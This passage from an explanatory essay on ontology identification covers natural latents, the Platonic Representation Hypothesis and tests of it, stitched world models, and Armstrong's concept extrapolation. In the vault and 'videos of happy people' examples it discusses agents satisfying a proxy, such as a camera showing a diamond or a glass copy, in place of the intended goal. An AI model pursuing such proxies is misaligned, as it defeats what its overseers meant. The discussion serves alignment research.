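The converse also holds. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, because once we know $X_1$ we can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$, for the same reason. Alice's variable has to be a function of whichever one Bob chooses, so it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the definition of redundancy. Alice therefore has her guarantee exactly when her variable is a natural latent.

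This result would help de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent. Any quantum theory that explains why distant regions of the gas resemble each other must contain enough information to work out the temperature, even if atoms don't appear in it.

In practice the two properties usually hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every possible bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

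The coin's bias is an exact mediator, since the two batches are independent once we know it. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same majority. They tend to disagree only if the coin's chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possible range. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. If $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ are the errors in mediation and redundancy, the theorem says that the bias determines the majority to within

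$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

The majority is not a natural latent because it isn't a mediator. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, which can't be inferred from "mostly heads" alone.

### What does the guarantee assume?

The strongest assumption is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. An agent usually replaces a model because the new one predicts something different. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that getting from the left end to the right end takes three steps, and the new one predicts four, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as they stand.

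Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two chosen observations, so the old theory can be wrong about other things. That agreement must be exact, although the 2025 theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows why with a counterexample in which two agents' predictions are approximately the same but their natural latents don't contain approximately the same information.

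Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe in the same way. A single coin flip reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent for two batches of 1,000 flips but not for two single flips. In the vault, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are images from two cameras, whether the stone is real can't be a natural latent, because neither image determines it. Whether the stone *looks* like a diamond might be one. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are instead the results of two laboratory tests that can each identify diamond, whether the stone is real becomes redundant. The guarantee therefore covers real diamonds only if Alice and Bob both make predictions about test results like these.

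Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. When one exists, the theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell note that the two sides would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Do separately trained networks end up with the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents, since these are the least information a system has to keep to predict one part of the world from another. They cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues as evidence that concepts converge. The paper proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some train on images and others on text.

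Huh and colleagues compared vision networks and language models on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture $i$, the vision network picks the $k = 10$ most similar pictures, $N^A(i)$, and the language model picks the 10 most similar captions, $N^B(i)$. The score is the average overlap,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^A(i) \cap N^B(i)|}{k}$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for random choices. More capable language models agreed more with the vision networks.

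Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some measures of similarity rise just because networks get larger. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between capability and one widely used measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and the overlap between neighbors stayed near 0.85.

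Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast on a larger scale. It compares the shortest set of links that joins all the samples in each network. Networks increasingly agreed on which samples were linked, but the agreement weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. An embedding reward depends on distances, so it may carry over from one network to another less well than a goal that depends only on which things belong together.

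The agreement also seems to be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overlap in nearest neighbors for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the neighbors came from 15 million samples instead of 1,024. With so many candidates, a car's nearest neighbors might be cars in the same pose for a vision network, but cars of the same make for a language model. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data agreed about equally well at both sample sizes.

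*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) is more favorable to the hypothesis. It tested 21 language models and found that the more capable ones still agreed more with a vision network, provided the captions were accurate and informative. On such captions the overlap exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks trained on the same kind of data. But these comparisons used 1,024 samples at a time, so they don't show that the networks agree on distinctions as fine as the one between a diamond and a good glass copy.

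Some similarity between models doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. The models had similar designs and received the same text, so they could score highly without having learned any concepts. The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* adds that today's networks learn from a world already filtered through human instruments and theories. If so, agreement among these networks is a reason to expect that people can translate them, but not necessarily that people can translate an AI that collects its own data with unfamiliar instruments.

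Researchers have also begun to translate between networks using only the structure of their representations, much as de Blanc proposed. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes recent work that does this without examples of matching inputs, and tries a similar method on brain scans from different people. Koepke and colleagues caution that similar results for images and text come from restricted settings, such as sets of 100 image categories.

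The closest test of world models is *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026). They trained versions of DINO-WM on different frozen image encoders. The predictors built on three transformer encoders, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, generally became more alike during training. A predictor built on ResNet, an older kind of network, did not clearly converge with them.

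They then joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, froze both halves, and trained only small adapter networks to translate between them. The table shows how often a planner using the combined model reached its goal.

| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
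| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Every combination worked fairly well on PointMaze, but on Wall the combinations that began with MAE almost always failed. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning on that task, since an adapter can't supply information that the first half lacks. However, the complete MAE model reached the goal on Wall 56% of the time, so its first half must have contained much of the information a planner needs. The adapter may have failed to pass that information on in a form the other half could use.

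### When translation needs a value judgment

Even a perfect translator can't determine what a goal should cover when the new model draws distinctions that the old one lacked. Suppose a diamond maximizer learns about neutrons and finds that most carbon nuclei have six, but some, called carbon-14, have eight. Both kinds form the same chemical bonds, though carbon-14 is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. De Blanc's procedure would probably map both to the old concept because they behave so similarly. That is a reasonable default, but the old goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count.

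Questions about people are harder. Someone who cares about persons and then learns that minds consist of many separate abilities has to decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has only some of those abilities. Knowing more about chimpanzee brains would help with the decision but would not be enough to settle it.

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontology identification is several problems that need different methods. Sometimes the new model is more detailed, and translation may be easy or extremely hard. In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a gesture that is neutral in one culture is an insult in another. If so, there may be no general formula for utility rebinding.

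A related argument concerns automated ontology identification, in which an algorithm learns to answer a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from cases people can judge. Suppose the algorithm always produces a read-out that never gives a false "yes" and gives a correct "yes" in at least one case outside its training data. Engineers could add the new cases to the data and run the algorithm again. If they could repeat this until no cases were left, the final read-out would be correct in every case, including those in which people would have to rethink what they meant by "diamond". But the training labels contained no information about people's values, so it's hard to see how the read-out could match what people would decide.

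The researchers who made this argument hoped it would lead to a proof that no such algorithm exists, but they did not find one. Critics replied that the argument starts from questions with objective answers but draws conclusions about questions without them. A read-out could return "ambiguous" in the unclear cases, and a planner could choose plans that leave the diamond clearly intact. Repeating the process might also leave many cases uncovered.

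The critics seem right that a useful read-out doesn't have to settle every case, but deciding which cases to label "ambiguous" can still take some knowledge of what people care about. Suppose a robot could replace an object with its exact mirror image. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, but a mirror-image dog would look healthy and then starve, because the molecules in ordinary food would have the wrong shape for its body to use. A read-out based only on appearance would accept both replacements.

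Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could extend human values to new situations, treats carrying a goal over to a new model of the world as a skill an AI needs to learn. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of essays, defines this skill as taking a concept or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. Defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields would be an extreme example. A 2023 primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, also titled *Concept Extrapolation*, uses "model splintering" to mean the way features and concepts shift as the world changes. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong placed new laws of physics and merely unfamiliar places on a single continuum. He said there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept and sometimes several.

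When there are several, Armstrong suggests that the AI generate the candidates and either ask people to choose or pursue a cautious mixture. One such mixture adds the logarithms of two candidate rewards:

$$R = \log R_1 + \log R_2$$

In the vault example, let $R_1$ be the probability that the diamond is present and $R_2$ the probability that the camera shows one. Guarding the vault makes both 0.9, for a score of about $-0.21$. Installing a glass copy makes $R_1 = 0$, for a score of minus infinity. The planner therefore guards the vault, even though no one specified which reward was intended.

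This also works for carbon-14 as long as the agent can make ordinary diamonds, which count under either reading. If only carbon-14 were available, the narrower reading would give every plan a reward of zero. The mixture would then score every plan at minus infinity, and someone would have to decide whether carbon-14 diamonds count. The method also requires the intended reward to be among the candidates. In Armstrong's example, an AI trained on videos of happy people has to generate "make people happy" as a candidate as well as "make videos of happy people". An AI whose model can't represent the difference between a diamond and a copy could not propose the right candidate.

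### Has any trained agent failed in this way?

There seems to be no published case of a trained agent that replaced its own world model and then pursued the wrong thing because its goal did not carry over. In 2016, Pärnpuu explained that the problem had not yet come up in practice because programmers still controlled how their systems represented the world and could step in by hand. Dreamer 4's developers kept similar control by freezing the world model once its reward head had learned to predict rewards from it.

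The nearest practical analogue would be to replace the encoder underneath a fixed reward head. The head would still apply the same function to the same vector positions, but those positions would now represent different things, so its output would probably be meaningless until someone trained an adapter. Li, Ma and colleagues came close to this experiment with their combined predictors, though they swapped parts of a predictor and kept no reward head. Their results suggest that an adapter can often restore most of an agent's performance but sometimes restores almost none. The failures were easy to notice because the agent stopped reaching its goals. De Blanc's problem would be more dangerous in an agent that stayed competent while its goal changed slightly. Researchers could look for such a change by upgrading an agent's world model, fitting an adapter without reward labels, and testing the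 agent on cases where the intended goal and the things that usually accompany it don't occur together.
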